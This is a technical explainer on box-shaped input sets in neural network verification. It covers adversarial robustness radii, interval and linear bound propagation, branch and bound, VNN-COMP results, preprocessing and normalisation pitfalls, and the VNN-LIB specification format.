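# Box-shaped input sets in neural network verification: what they cover, what they miss and when they are realistic

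## Box-shaped input sets and what a proof over one establishes

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. A classifier for small colour photographs, for instance, takes 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each) and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about such a function for a whole set of inputs at once. Whoever wants a proof has to supply the input set and the property that the outputs must satisfy on it. Together these make up a specification. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, a summary of the field's annual contest, put the question in a form that comes to this, for a network N, an input set X and a set Y of acceptable outputs:

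for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove this statement or find a counterexample, which is a point x in X where N(x) is outside Y.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) works through a toy example, a small network with one input and one output that returns any input between 0 and 1 unchanged. The input set is that interval, and the property to check is that the output stays below 0.5. The property is false, and the paper's program finds the counterexample 0.5. If the input set is instead the interval from 0 to 0.4, the property is true for the same network. The verdict depends as much on the input set as on the network, and in most published work that set is a box.

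### Boxes, balls and bounding boxes

A box, or hyperrectangle, has a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for each of the n input coordinates, and contains every list of numbers that respects all of them:

box(l, u) = {x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1, …, n}.

A box-shaped input set is a rectangle when there are two inputs and a brick when there are three. Each input has its own fixed bounds, so a high value for one never narrows the range allowed for another.

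The best-known box is the l-infinity ball, whose sides all have the same half-width ε, its radius, around a centre c:

ball(c, ε) = {x : |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for i = 1, …, n}.

The l-infinity ball is named after the l-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. Every l-infinity ball is a box, with lᵢ = cᵢ − ε and uᵢ = cᵢ + ε, but many useful boxes are not l-infinity balls. A single half-width rarely suits both a distance in feet and an angle in radians, so a box over both needs unequal sides. Other boxes hold some coordinates fixed, with lᵢ = uᵢ. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), for example, defines robustness queries in which only a listed subset of the features may change. Clipping bounds to the valid input range can also produce a box that is not an l-infinity ball. If a pixel has the value 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the radius is 8/255,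 or about 0.031, the lower bound would be −0.021, which is not a valid pixel value. Clipping that bound to 0 leaves an interval from 0 to 0.041, which is no longer centered on the original value.

A bounding box starts from a set of points S instead of a centre. It is the smallest box that contains them all:

lᵢ = the minimum of sᵢ over all s in S, and uᵢ = the maximum of sᵢ over all s in S.

The smallest box containing the two points (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.7 in the second. It therefore also contains (0.6, 0.7), where both values are high, although in the data each value is high only when the other is low.

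Changes are also often measured with the l2 norm or the l0 "norm". The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its balls are round. The l0 "norm" counts how many coordinates changed, regardless of how much. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) considers inputs in which at most k coordinates change, each by at most ε. That set is a box if the specification names the k coordinates in advance, but if an attacker may pick them, it is a union of boxes, one for each possible choice. For two values out of 3,072, there are about 4.7 million choices.

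An l-infinity ball includes images in which every value changes slightly, but none in which any value changes a lot. At radius 8/255, each value of the 32 by 32 colour image can move by about 3% of its full range. If all 3,072 values move that far, the image reaches a corner of the box, at an l2 distance of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 from the centre. The middle of a face is only 0.031 from the centre, and a point drawn uniformly at random from the box is typically about 1.0 away. Switching a single value of the original image from 0 to 1 gives an l2 distance of exactly 1.0, but the new image is far outside the box because that value has moved by about 32 times the radius. A small scratch on a photograph falls outside the box for the same reason. The box also has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with 925 digits, so checking them one by one is impossible.

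### Where the small box came from

Interest in small sets around an image goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change, measured in l2, that would push an image into a wrong class. The only box in their formulation was the legal range from 0 to 1 for each pixel. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the altered images, called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. This contradicted the common assumption that a classifier which gets an image right will also get its near neighbours right, since an imperceptible change does not alter what the image shows. Random noise did far less harm: on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian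 noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced it only to 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the l-infinity ball a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond differently to two inputs whose entries all differ by less than that. They also proposed an explanation for why such small changes do damage, using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a fixed radius ε, the effect therefore grows in proportion to n. At 8/255 and 3,072 inputs, the output moves by about 96m, whereas changing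 one input of average weight across its whole range moves it by m.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies its radius differently for photographs and for MNIST. For photographs it uses 0.007, which on the network's input scale matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. For MNIST it uses 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, on the grounds that the digits are practically black and white and people can still read them easily after a change of that size. The MNIST radius is more than sixty times 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and it rests on a judgement about human readers, not on sensor precision.

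Attacks of this kind show that a network fails somewhere. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that a given region contains no failures, and they tried their solver on ACAS Xu, a set of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with five inputs each. Some of their tests checked local robustness, meaning that the predicted class stays the same throughout an input set around a given input. They tested five arbitrary points at five l-infinity radii between 0.01 and 0.1, in the numerical units of the network's inputs. Around one point, the solver found counterexamples at 0.05 and above and proved robustness at 0.025. Around another, it proved robustness at every radius, taking 6 seconds at 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. Katz and colleagues expected points to differ in this way and concluded that acceptable radii would have to be set individually for each point.

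Their other questions had no reference input. One was whether the network ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching. The input set was again a box, with sides measured in feet, radians and feet per second.

### An attacker's powers or an operating range

A box can represent a threat model or an operating range. A threat model states what an attacker or the environment can change in the input, and by how much. Brix and colleagues read the l-infinity ball this way, as the set of inputs an attacker can choose from. An operating range is the span of conditions in which the system has to work.

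A box can describe a threat model or an operating range, and the two are easy to confuse because the verifier does the same calculation for both. Suppose a network reads a pressure sensor and the box runs from 95 to 105 kilopascals. As a threat model, the box means that the true pressure is 100 and that a fault or a saboteur can shift the reading by up to 5. The output should then stay the same as at 100. As an operating range, the box means that the true pressure varies between 95 and 105. The output should then be right at each pressure, which may well require it to change. If it does, requiring a constant output would be a mistake in the specification, and a network that met it would give wrong outputs at some pressures.

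The meaning of a counterexample also depends on what the box represents. If it represents the changes an attacker can make, even a rare counterexample matters, because the attacker will search for it. If the box represents an operating range, someone has to check whether that combination of values can occur in service. If it can't, the box is too large.

Current practice uses both kinds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes one benchmark that uses l-infinity balls of radius 1/255 around CIFAR-10 photographs. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, tests a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, and it includes both kinds. Its robustness properties vary between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40% around a test point. Its "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected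 range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Some boxes fit neither reading. A power-grid benchmark in the same contest perturbs the electrical load in a way that its proposers acknowledge does not exactly match physical laws. They adjusted the size of the perturbation according to whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. This is a reasonable way to make a contest hard, but a proof over such a box is evidence about the verifier and rather weak evidence about a power grid.

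### Proved, violated or undecided

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it decides every property, given enough time. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure is both. They also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. No known method is fast in every case for problems of this class, so a complete verifier may need more time than is available. Their solver timed out on 4 of the 45 networks for one property.

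According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), state-of-the-art verifiers are usually sound but incomplete so that they can handle large networks. Dvijotham and colleagues, for example, compute an upper limit on how badly a network could violate a property anywhere in the input set. If the limit is below zero, no violation exists and the property is proved. If it is above zero, the property may be false, or it may be true and the limit too loose to show it. An undecided result is therefore not evidence that the network is fragile. Brix and colleagues point out that a counterexample may still exist when an attack fails to find one, so a failed attack is not evidence of robustness either.

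A program can enter a verification contest without being sound. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, samples the input set, refines the most extreme outputs it finds and reports that a property holds if those outputs satisfy it. Its own description calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Anyone who reads that a network was "verified" should therefore check whether the tool used was sound.

Rounding is a subtler difficulty, because most verification methods reason about real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Katz and colleagues also used floating point inside the solver, for speed, and conceded that their safeguards against accumulated error do not guarantee soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the one that people deploy. For a related reason, the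 2026 contest requires counterexamples to lie inside the stated box, with no tolerance. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input bounds by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it with a point just outside the box.

Papers usually report results for a whole test set as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust at a stated radius. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. At radius 8/255, the verifier proves robustness for 600 of those, finds counterexamples for 250 and leaves 50 undecided. Certified accuracy is 60%, and the true share of correct and robust images is between 60% and 65%. Contest scores measure something different. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark at radius 1/255, the proposers first removed the images on which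 an attack succeeded and those that a basic method could already prove, then kept 100 per network, so a tool that proves 70 of these has not shown a certified accuracy of 70%.

### Inside and outside the box

A sound proof holds at every point in its box, so it covers every combination of changes, however unlikely, which no amount of sampling can do. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on MNIST digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, which amounts to training on random corners of the box. They tested it on corners chosen by moving each pixel in the direction that increases the network's error. It misclassified 86.2% of them, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without the random changes. A network trained on corners chosen to increase its error misclassified 17.9%. Random changes tend to cancel one another out, and they almost never form the harmful combination.

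A proof over a box also holds for every subset of the box. The l2 ball of radius 8/255 fits inside the l-infinity ball of the same radius, so a proof for the l-infinity ball covers it too, though on a 32 by 32 image the l2 ball is a very small set. A proof over the bounding box of a collection of images covers every image in the collection. A counterexample in one set is also a counterexample in any larger set. A counterexample in a bounding box may be one of the extra points, like (0.6, 0.7) above, that the box includes only because of its shape, in which case the property may still hold on the data.

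A proof over a box establishes nothing about inputs outside it. A network proved robust at 8/255 may still fail at 9/255, or on the same photograph rotated by a few degrees. A local proof also concerns only one input, and the next input will probably lie outside every proved box. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured this on MNIST in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* and found that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. To show why, they compare a test image of the digit 1 with its nearest training image. The training image had an adversarial example at an l-infinity distance of 0.2, and the test image lay further away than that. Any l-infinity ball around the training image large enough to include the test image would therefore also include the adversarial example, so the robustness property is false over that ball.

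## How a verifier computes with a box

A program can compute sound bounds on a network's output over a whole box in about the time it takes to run the network twice. This is possible because a network is a chain of simple steps, and each step is easy to bound when every number has its own fixed range. A network with two inputs is enough to show how:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

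Let x₁ run from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from 0 to 1. This box is an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point (1, 0.5). Suppose the specification requires y ≥ 0. The property holds with no margin, because y = 0 wherever x₂ = 0. A verifier has to prove the property without trying every point.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network, one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If the incoming box has centre μ and half-widths r, the outgoing one has

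centre Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is the table W with all minus signs removed. An input with half-width r can push the sum up or down by at most r times the size of its weight, and in the worst case all the inputs push the same way. In the example, x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.5 and half-width 1, so it lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.5 and also half-width 1, because the minus sign drops out, so it lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

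ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can apply it to just the two ends of each range. This gives h₁ between 0.5 and 2.5 and h₂ between 0 and 1.5. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives y ≥ −1.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) say in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network. The bound is sound, but here it is too loose to prove the property. For y to reach −1, the same input would have to give h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1.5, but h₁ is 0.5 only at (0.5, 0) and h₂ is 1.5 only at (1.5, 0). Interval arithmetic replaces the true set of (h₁, h₂) pairs with its bounding box, which includes pairs that no input produces. In a deep network, this happens again at every layer.

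Gowal and colleagues lose less precision at the last layer. To show that one class always outscores another, they bound the difference between the two scores as a single linear function of the previous layer's outputs, instead of bounding each score separately and comparing the worst cases.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

A tighter method keeps track of how each number depends on the inputs. Linear layers pose no difficulty, since a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The ReLU units are the obstacle, and only some of them. Suppose the number z entering a unit lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit returns z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. A unit is called unstable when l is negative and u is positive, and then the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

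a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), for any fixed a from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The verifier can choose the slope a of the lower line. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which picks a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

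In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The second unit is unstable, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, and its upper line is h₂ ≤ 0.75·(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5). Since y falls as h₂ rises, this line gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75·(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) = 0.25·x₁ + 1.75·x₂ − 0.375.

The smallest value of the right-hand side on the box is −0.25, at (0.5, 0). This bound is much tighter than −1 because most of x₁ cancels out, which interval arithmetic cannot take into account. An upper bound on y needs the lower line instead. With a = 1 the result is y ≤ 2·x₂ ≤ 2, which happens to be exact, while a = 0 would give the looser bound 2.5.

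For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. At each ReLU layer it replaces every unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same backward substitution in a related method, DeepPoly, which ends by inserting the input bounds. The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first run the procedure for every earlier layer. For m layers of n units each, Zhang and colleagues say the computation grows as m²n³. Their 2018 program handled networks of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. By their account, the solver of Katz and colleagues finds the exact smallest harmful change, but could need several hours to do so for a network of 300 units.

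### The smallest value of a linear function

Backward substitution leaves a linear function c·x plus a constant, and the verifier needs its minimum over the input set. On a box, each coordinate can be settled on its own: take the lower bound where cᵢ is positive and the upper bound where cᵢ is negative. For an l-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀, this gives

minimum of c·x = c·x₀ − ε‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ = |c₁| + … + |cₙ|.

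In the example c is (0.25, 1.75), so c·x₀ = 1.125 and ε‖c‖₁ = 0.5 × 2 = 1. Subtracting 1 and the constant 0.375 from 1.125 gives −0.25 again. For a photograph, the verifier can find the worst of the 2³⁰⁷² corners by reading the signs of the 3,072 entries of c. The term ε‖c‖₁ is the same quantity as the ε·m·n of Goodfellow and colleagues. Sides of unequal length need no extra computation, because the term becomes |c₁|ε₁ + … + |cₙ|εₙ, with a separate half-width for each input.

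Other balls have a formula of the same form. Zhang and colleagues state it for every lp norm with p ≥ 1:

minimum of c·x = c·x₀ − ε‖c‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖c‖_q is called the dual of the lp norm. For an l2 ball, q is 2, so the formula uses the ordinary length of c. For an l1 ball, which limits the sum of all the changes to ε, q is infinite and the formula uses the largest single |cᵢ|. The linear function from the example has a minimum of about −0.13 over the l2 ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0.5), and −0.125 over the l1 ball. At this step, a round ball is as easy to handle as a box, but this changes when the set is clipped to the valid pixel range. The formula still applies to a clipped box, which is still a box, but a clipped ball has flat faces, so the formula gives only a lower bound that may be too low.

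At radius 0.25 around the same centre, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1, the second unit is no longer unstable, and y equals 2·x₂ throughout the box. The linear method then finds the exact minimum, 0.5. Besides changing the last term, widening a box makes more units unstable and increases the gap between their two lines, so the bounds get worse faster than the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore cannot solve for the largest radius they can prove, and instead search for it by trying a radius, then raising or lowering it.

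### Splitting on a ReLU

When the bound is too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. The second unit in the example is either active, with x₁ ≥ x₂, or inactive, with x₁ ≤ x₂. On the box, y = 2·x₂ ≥ 0 in the active case and y = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 in the inactive case. So y ≥ 0 on the whole box, which completes the proof. This bound is exact, since y = 0 at (1, 0).

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe the general procedure, branch and bound. The verifier takes an unsolved case, splits it in two and computes bounds for each part. It discards a part as soon as the lower bound proves the property there, and it stops if it finds a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including that of Katz and colleagues, are special cases of branch and bound. *Learning to Split* (2025)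 notes that a network with N ReLU units has up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive units. Once a combination is fixed, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. Branch and bound is useful only when it can discard most combinations long before fixing every unit.

A better method can avoid the loss in the inactive case above. The bound of 0.5 comes from the point (0.5, 0), where x₁ is larger than x₂, so the point does not belong to that case. The better method adds β·(x₁ − x₂) to the function, with β at least 0. In the inactive case this term is never positive, so the minimum of the new function is still a valid lower bound on y. With β = 1 the function becomes 2·x₁, whose minimum over the box is 1, the true minimum for the case. The constraint only changes the coefficients, so the input set is still a box and the one-line formula still applies. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021),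 in *Beta-CROWN*, built such parameters into bound propagation on graphics processors. They report speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programming, a general method for optimising linear functions under linear constraints.

### Splitting the box itself

The verifier can also cut the input box in two. Each half is again described by a lower and an upper bound per input, which *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) lists among the main advantages of splitting inputs. Everything above therefore works unchanged on each half, which would not be true for an l2 ball because its halves are not balls.

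One cut at x₂ = 0.5 is enough to verify the example. In the lower half x₁ is never smaller than x₂, so y = 2·x₂ ≥ 0, and in the upper half the linear method gives y ≥ 2/3. Cutting at x₁ = 1 instead leaves a half where the lower bound is −1/6, so the verifier has to split again. Bunel and colleagues tried two ways to choose which side to cut: take the longest, or estimate the effect of cutting each side and take the best.

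With 5 inputs, as in ACAS Xu, halving every side once gives 32 boxes and halving every side four times gives about a million, which is manageable on a graphics processor. With 3,072 inputs, halving every side once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and halving only a few sides doesn't help much. Suppose a unit in the first layer gives all n inputs weights of the same size. Halving one side of the box then shortens the range of values entering that unit by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for 5 inputs and 0.016% for 3,072. Splitting on an unstable ReLU removes the approximation at that unit, however many inputs there are.

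Image verifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs. However, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that input splitting works with any activation function, whereas splitting on units gives a complete verifier only if the units are piecewise linear, like ReLU. Whether input splitting is practical depends on the number of inputs that vary, which can be small even for a very large network. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 benchmark with image-generating networks of up to 68 million parameters and only 5 varying inputs.

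The number of pieces can be large even with few inputs. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) counted about 7.2 million subproblems when the verifier α,β-CROWN worked through the ACAS Xu benchmark. The paper reduced this number by reusing linear bounds that had failed to prove a property over a whole box. In the example, the bound 0.25·x₁ + 1.75·x₂ − 0.375 already proves y ≥ 0 wherever the bound is not negative. The remaining inputs form a thin triangle in which x₂ is never above 1/7, so the verifier can shrink the box to x₂ between 0 and 1/7. In that smaller box x₁ always exceeds x₂, so y = 2·x₂, which is never negative, and the verifier finishes the proof without any split.

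Zhou and colleagues replace the triangle with its bounding box because keeping the exact region would mean working with general polyhedra. They also tested a version that takes the constraints into account exactly, using multipliers like β. On ACAS Xu, the bounding-box version finished in 151 seconds and the exact version in 169, although the bounding-box version needed 3.1 million subproblems and the exact version only 1.5 million. The exact version was faster on harder problems. For one drone-stability task, it finished in about 22 hours, while the bounding-box version took 58 and α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time after three days.

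### What the leading tools combine

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification contest, and its name refers to two of the adjustments described above. The α stands for the free slopes of the lower ReLU lines. The tool does not fix them by a rule but adjusts them step by step to improve the final bound. Ryou and colleagues mention the reason for doing so: the lines that fit each unit most closely do not always give the best bound on the property. The β stands for the multipliers that carry the split constraints. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool adds further linear constraints called cutting planes, and on smaller networks it also hands the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general optimiser in which each unstable ReLU becomes a yes-or-no variable.

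The tools ranked below it use much the same methods. Vibecheck, in second place, combines bound propagation, adjustable slopes and a mixed-integer solver with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. PyRAT, in third place, propagates zonotopes, which are more flexible sets than boxes. It splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones, and it also accounts for floating-point rounding when run on an ordinary processor. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of splits is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later branch that contains it. SuperSimple, in ninth place, runs an attack and then linear bound propagation, without splitting. Its developer entered it partly to find out how many contest problems those two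 steps can solve.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

All of these methods analyze a network without changing it. Gowal and colleagues instead train networks so that plain interval arithmetic is enough to verify them. They propagate a box around each training image through the network and form a worst-case set of scores, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary error on the image and the error on these worst-case scores. Training starts with all the weight on the ordinary error and a box radius of 0. The weight then shifts until the two terms count equally, and the radius rises to its target. They found the gradual increase in radius necessary.

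Interval bounds on the resulting networks become surprisingly tight. For a CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, intervals alone showed that at most 68.4% of test images were misclassified somewhere in their box, and a solver that needs far more computation lowered that figure only to 68.0%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, 55.9% against 50.0%. The example suggests how a network can change so that its interval bounds become tighter. On the box of radius 0.25, y equals 2·x₂, and intervals give y ≥ 0 although the true minimum is 0.5. A network that computes ReLU(2·x₂) directly has the same outputs on that box and is therefore equally robust there, but intervals give the true minimum of 0.5 because the network has no large terms that must cancel.

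This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels, the interval-trained network misclassified 84% of unaltered images at a training radius of 1/255, against 49% for the same architecture with standard training. These results are from 2018, but the cause remains, since the second penalty still favors small bounds whether or not they help to classify images. Gowal and colleagues also warn that training against one verification method often produces a network that only that method can verify easily. If a different tool fails to verify such a network, the reason may be a mismatch between the tool and the training more than a lack of robustness.

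### Why computation favours boxes

These calculations may explain only part of the box's popularity. Dvijotham and colleagues require only that an input set be bounded and that a computer can efficiently maximise a linear function over it. Many shapes meet these conditions, including l2 balls and sets in which only k coordinates may change. Boxes have the further advantage that they remain boxes when clipped, halved or given unequal sides, so the same few lines of code work at every stage. File formats also encouraged the use of boxes. Ladner and colleagues report that the contest's standard specification language could not express linear arithmetic constraints until a new version appeared in 2026.

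The verifier's computation uses no information about attackers or sensors, and the 8-bit argument of Goodfellow and colleagues does not justify a radius of 8/255 or a box over temperature and pressure. A published specification may therefore use a box because someone found that the inputs vary that way, or only because the verifier runs fastest on boxes. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so evidence that the box is realistic has to come from the application.

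## Where to place the box and how to write it down

The verifier's box usually applies only to the list of numbers that enters the network. Before that, light falls on a sensor, software stores the result in a file, and a program resizes the image and rescales its values. An attacker can intervene at these earlier stages, by changing the scene with a sticker on a road sign or by editing the file.

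Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They write e for the function that turns an object in the outside world into the network's input. A proof about the network supports a claim about the whole system only if someone also shows how the two are connected. For a box, the condition to check is:

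for every realistic object p, e(p) lies in the box.

As with a bounding box, any extra points that e never produces leave a proof valid but may turn up as counterexamples.

### What preprocessing does to a box

Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no answer encoded as 1 or 0. A specification can list the two values as alternatives, but every such list multiplies the number of cases, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. The box then also contains values such as 0.97, which correspond to neither answer. SAT ReLU, a synthetic benchmark in the 2026 verification contest, keeps the box and adds a second network output that is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample counts only if this output is not positive.

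Image files have a milder version of the problem. In a file with 8 bits per colour value, each value can take one of 256 levels. A box of radius 8/255 around a stored value contains up to 17 of these levels and everything in between. A counterexample with values between levels matters if the attacker can write directly to the network's input. An attacker who can only upload a file has to round the values, and the rounded image may no longer fool the network.

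Resizing can also turn a box into another shape. Suppose a program shrinks a row of three pixels a, b and c to two by averaging neighbours, which gives (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2. If each pixel can change by up to ε, so can each average. But the first average can't rise by ε while the second falls by ε, because b would have to rise and fall at once. The difference between the averages can change by at most ε, whereas a box of radius ε around the two averages would allow it to change by 2ε.

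This kind of resizing is linear, so a verification engineer can make it the network's first layer and place the box on the original pixels. The linear bounds described earlier then keep track of the shared pixel b. An aircraft-taxiing benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe puts an image generator in front of the controller and places the box on the generator's inputs. These are the aircraft's sideways position, heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof then applies to the images the generator produces, which may differ from what a camera would record.

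The stages before the network can affect results a great deal even without an attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms when it considered the whole image recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. A box around the network's input covers such differences only if someone has measured them and made the box wide enough.

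### Normalising, clipping and units

Most image classifiers normalise their inputs. For each colour channel, they subtract a mean m and divide by a standard deviation s, so a pixel value x becomes (x − m)/s. Subtracting the mean only moves the centre of the box, but the division changes its half-width from ε to ε/s. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations are about 0.247 for red, 0.243 for green and 0.262 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 becomes about 0.127, 0.129 and 0.120. Normalisation therefore turns the l-infinity ball over the pixels into a box with slightly unequal sides. It adds no extra points, because each normalised value depends on only one original value.

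The legal range of 0 to 1 also changes, becoming −m/s to (1 − m)/s. If the mean for red is 0.491, the legal range is about −1.988 to 2.061. The clipped interval around a nearly black red value of 0.01, from 0 to 0.041, becomes −1.988 to −1.820. Its width is about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a value in the middle of the range.

The most misleading mistake is to apply the radius after normalising without dividing by s. A half-width of 8/255 on the normalised scale is about 2/255 in pixel values, so the proof is correct but covers a box with sides about a quarter as long as claimed. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracies of 66.04% at 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255 for networks of the same design, each trained for its own radius. The comparison is rough because the training differs, but confusing the two radii could make a network look nearly twice as robust as it is.

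Published radii do not always come with units. The traffic-sign benchmark in the same contest uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, and its description doesn't name a scale. These radii only make sense on a scale from 0 to 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 even a radius of 1 would include every possible image.

Leaving out the clip is a safer mistake, since the larger box contains the clipped one and any proof still holds. But the verifier may fail to prove a true property, or return a counterexample with negative brightness. The effect is largest on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. At Goodfellow and colleagues' radius of 0.25, nearly every side of the box would have about half its length outside the legal range.

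Clipping on the wrong scale is worse. If a program normalises the bounds first and then clips them to the range from 0 to 1, both ends of the dark pixel's interval become 0, which on the normalised scale stands for the mean value of 0.491. The verifier then checks a mid-range value instead of a nearly black one and returns a proof about a different image. A simple way to catch this is to convert the final bounds back to pixel values and check that the original image lies between them.

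### A query in VNN-LIB

Contest tools read the network from a file in the ONNX format, which many machine-learning programs can write, and the specification from a file in a language called VNN-LIB. The file describes the counterexamples, so it contains the input set together with the opposite of the desired property. Take a network with two inputs and three class scores. The first input is the dark red value from above. The second is a green value of 0.5, with a mean of 0.482. The correct class is number 0. In version 1.0 of the language, the constraints are:

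```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.988))
(assert (<= X_0 -1.820))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.056))
(assert (<= X_1 0.204))
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

The first four lines define the box, with every bound rounded outward so that the written box contains the intended one. The last line requires class 1 or class 2 to score at least as high as class 0. If the verifier finds values that satisfy all five lines, it returns "sat" (satisfiable), and those values are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, it returns "unsat", and the property holds.

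The specification writer has to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. Someone who forgets, and writes that class 0 must win, will get "sat" as soon as the verifier tries the original image. Swapping a lower and an upper bound is more dangerous, because the box is then empty and the answer is "unsat" for any network. A quick test is to delete the last line and run the query again, which should then return "sat".

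### What version 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers consequently wrote tools that accept incompatible variants of the language. A query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output, and could not constrain values inside the network. The language also had no way to specify whether numbers were real or 32-bit floating-point. Files were long as well. A robustness specification for 792 inputs and 10 classes takes a couple of thousand lines, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, although the same condition takes one line of mathematics.

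Benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the network. The aircraft-taxiing benchmark compares the controller's output with a linear function of its input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side and a linear layer that does the comparison. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines, so its proposers built those into the network. Roy and colleagues object to the related practice of merging several networks into one file before verification. They argue that the merged file is not what people deploy and that the verifier cannot share bounds between copies of the same network.

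A query in version 2.0, published in 2026, starts with the version number and then declares each network before constraining it:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,3]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.988))
```

The declaration gives every input and output a number type and a shape. This prevents some mistakes with images, where a plain numbered list doesn't show whether the second value is the green value of the first pixel or the red value of the next. But if a network has several inputs, the tool matches them to the ONNX file by order and ignores their names, so a user can still swap two inputs of the same type and shape without noticing.

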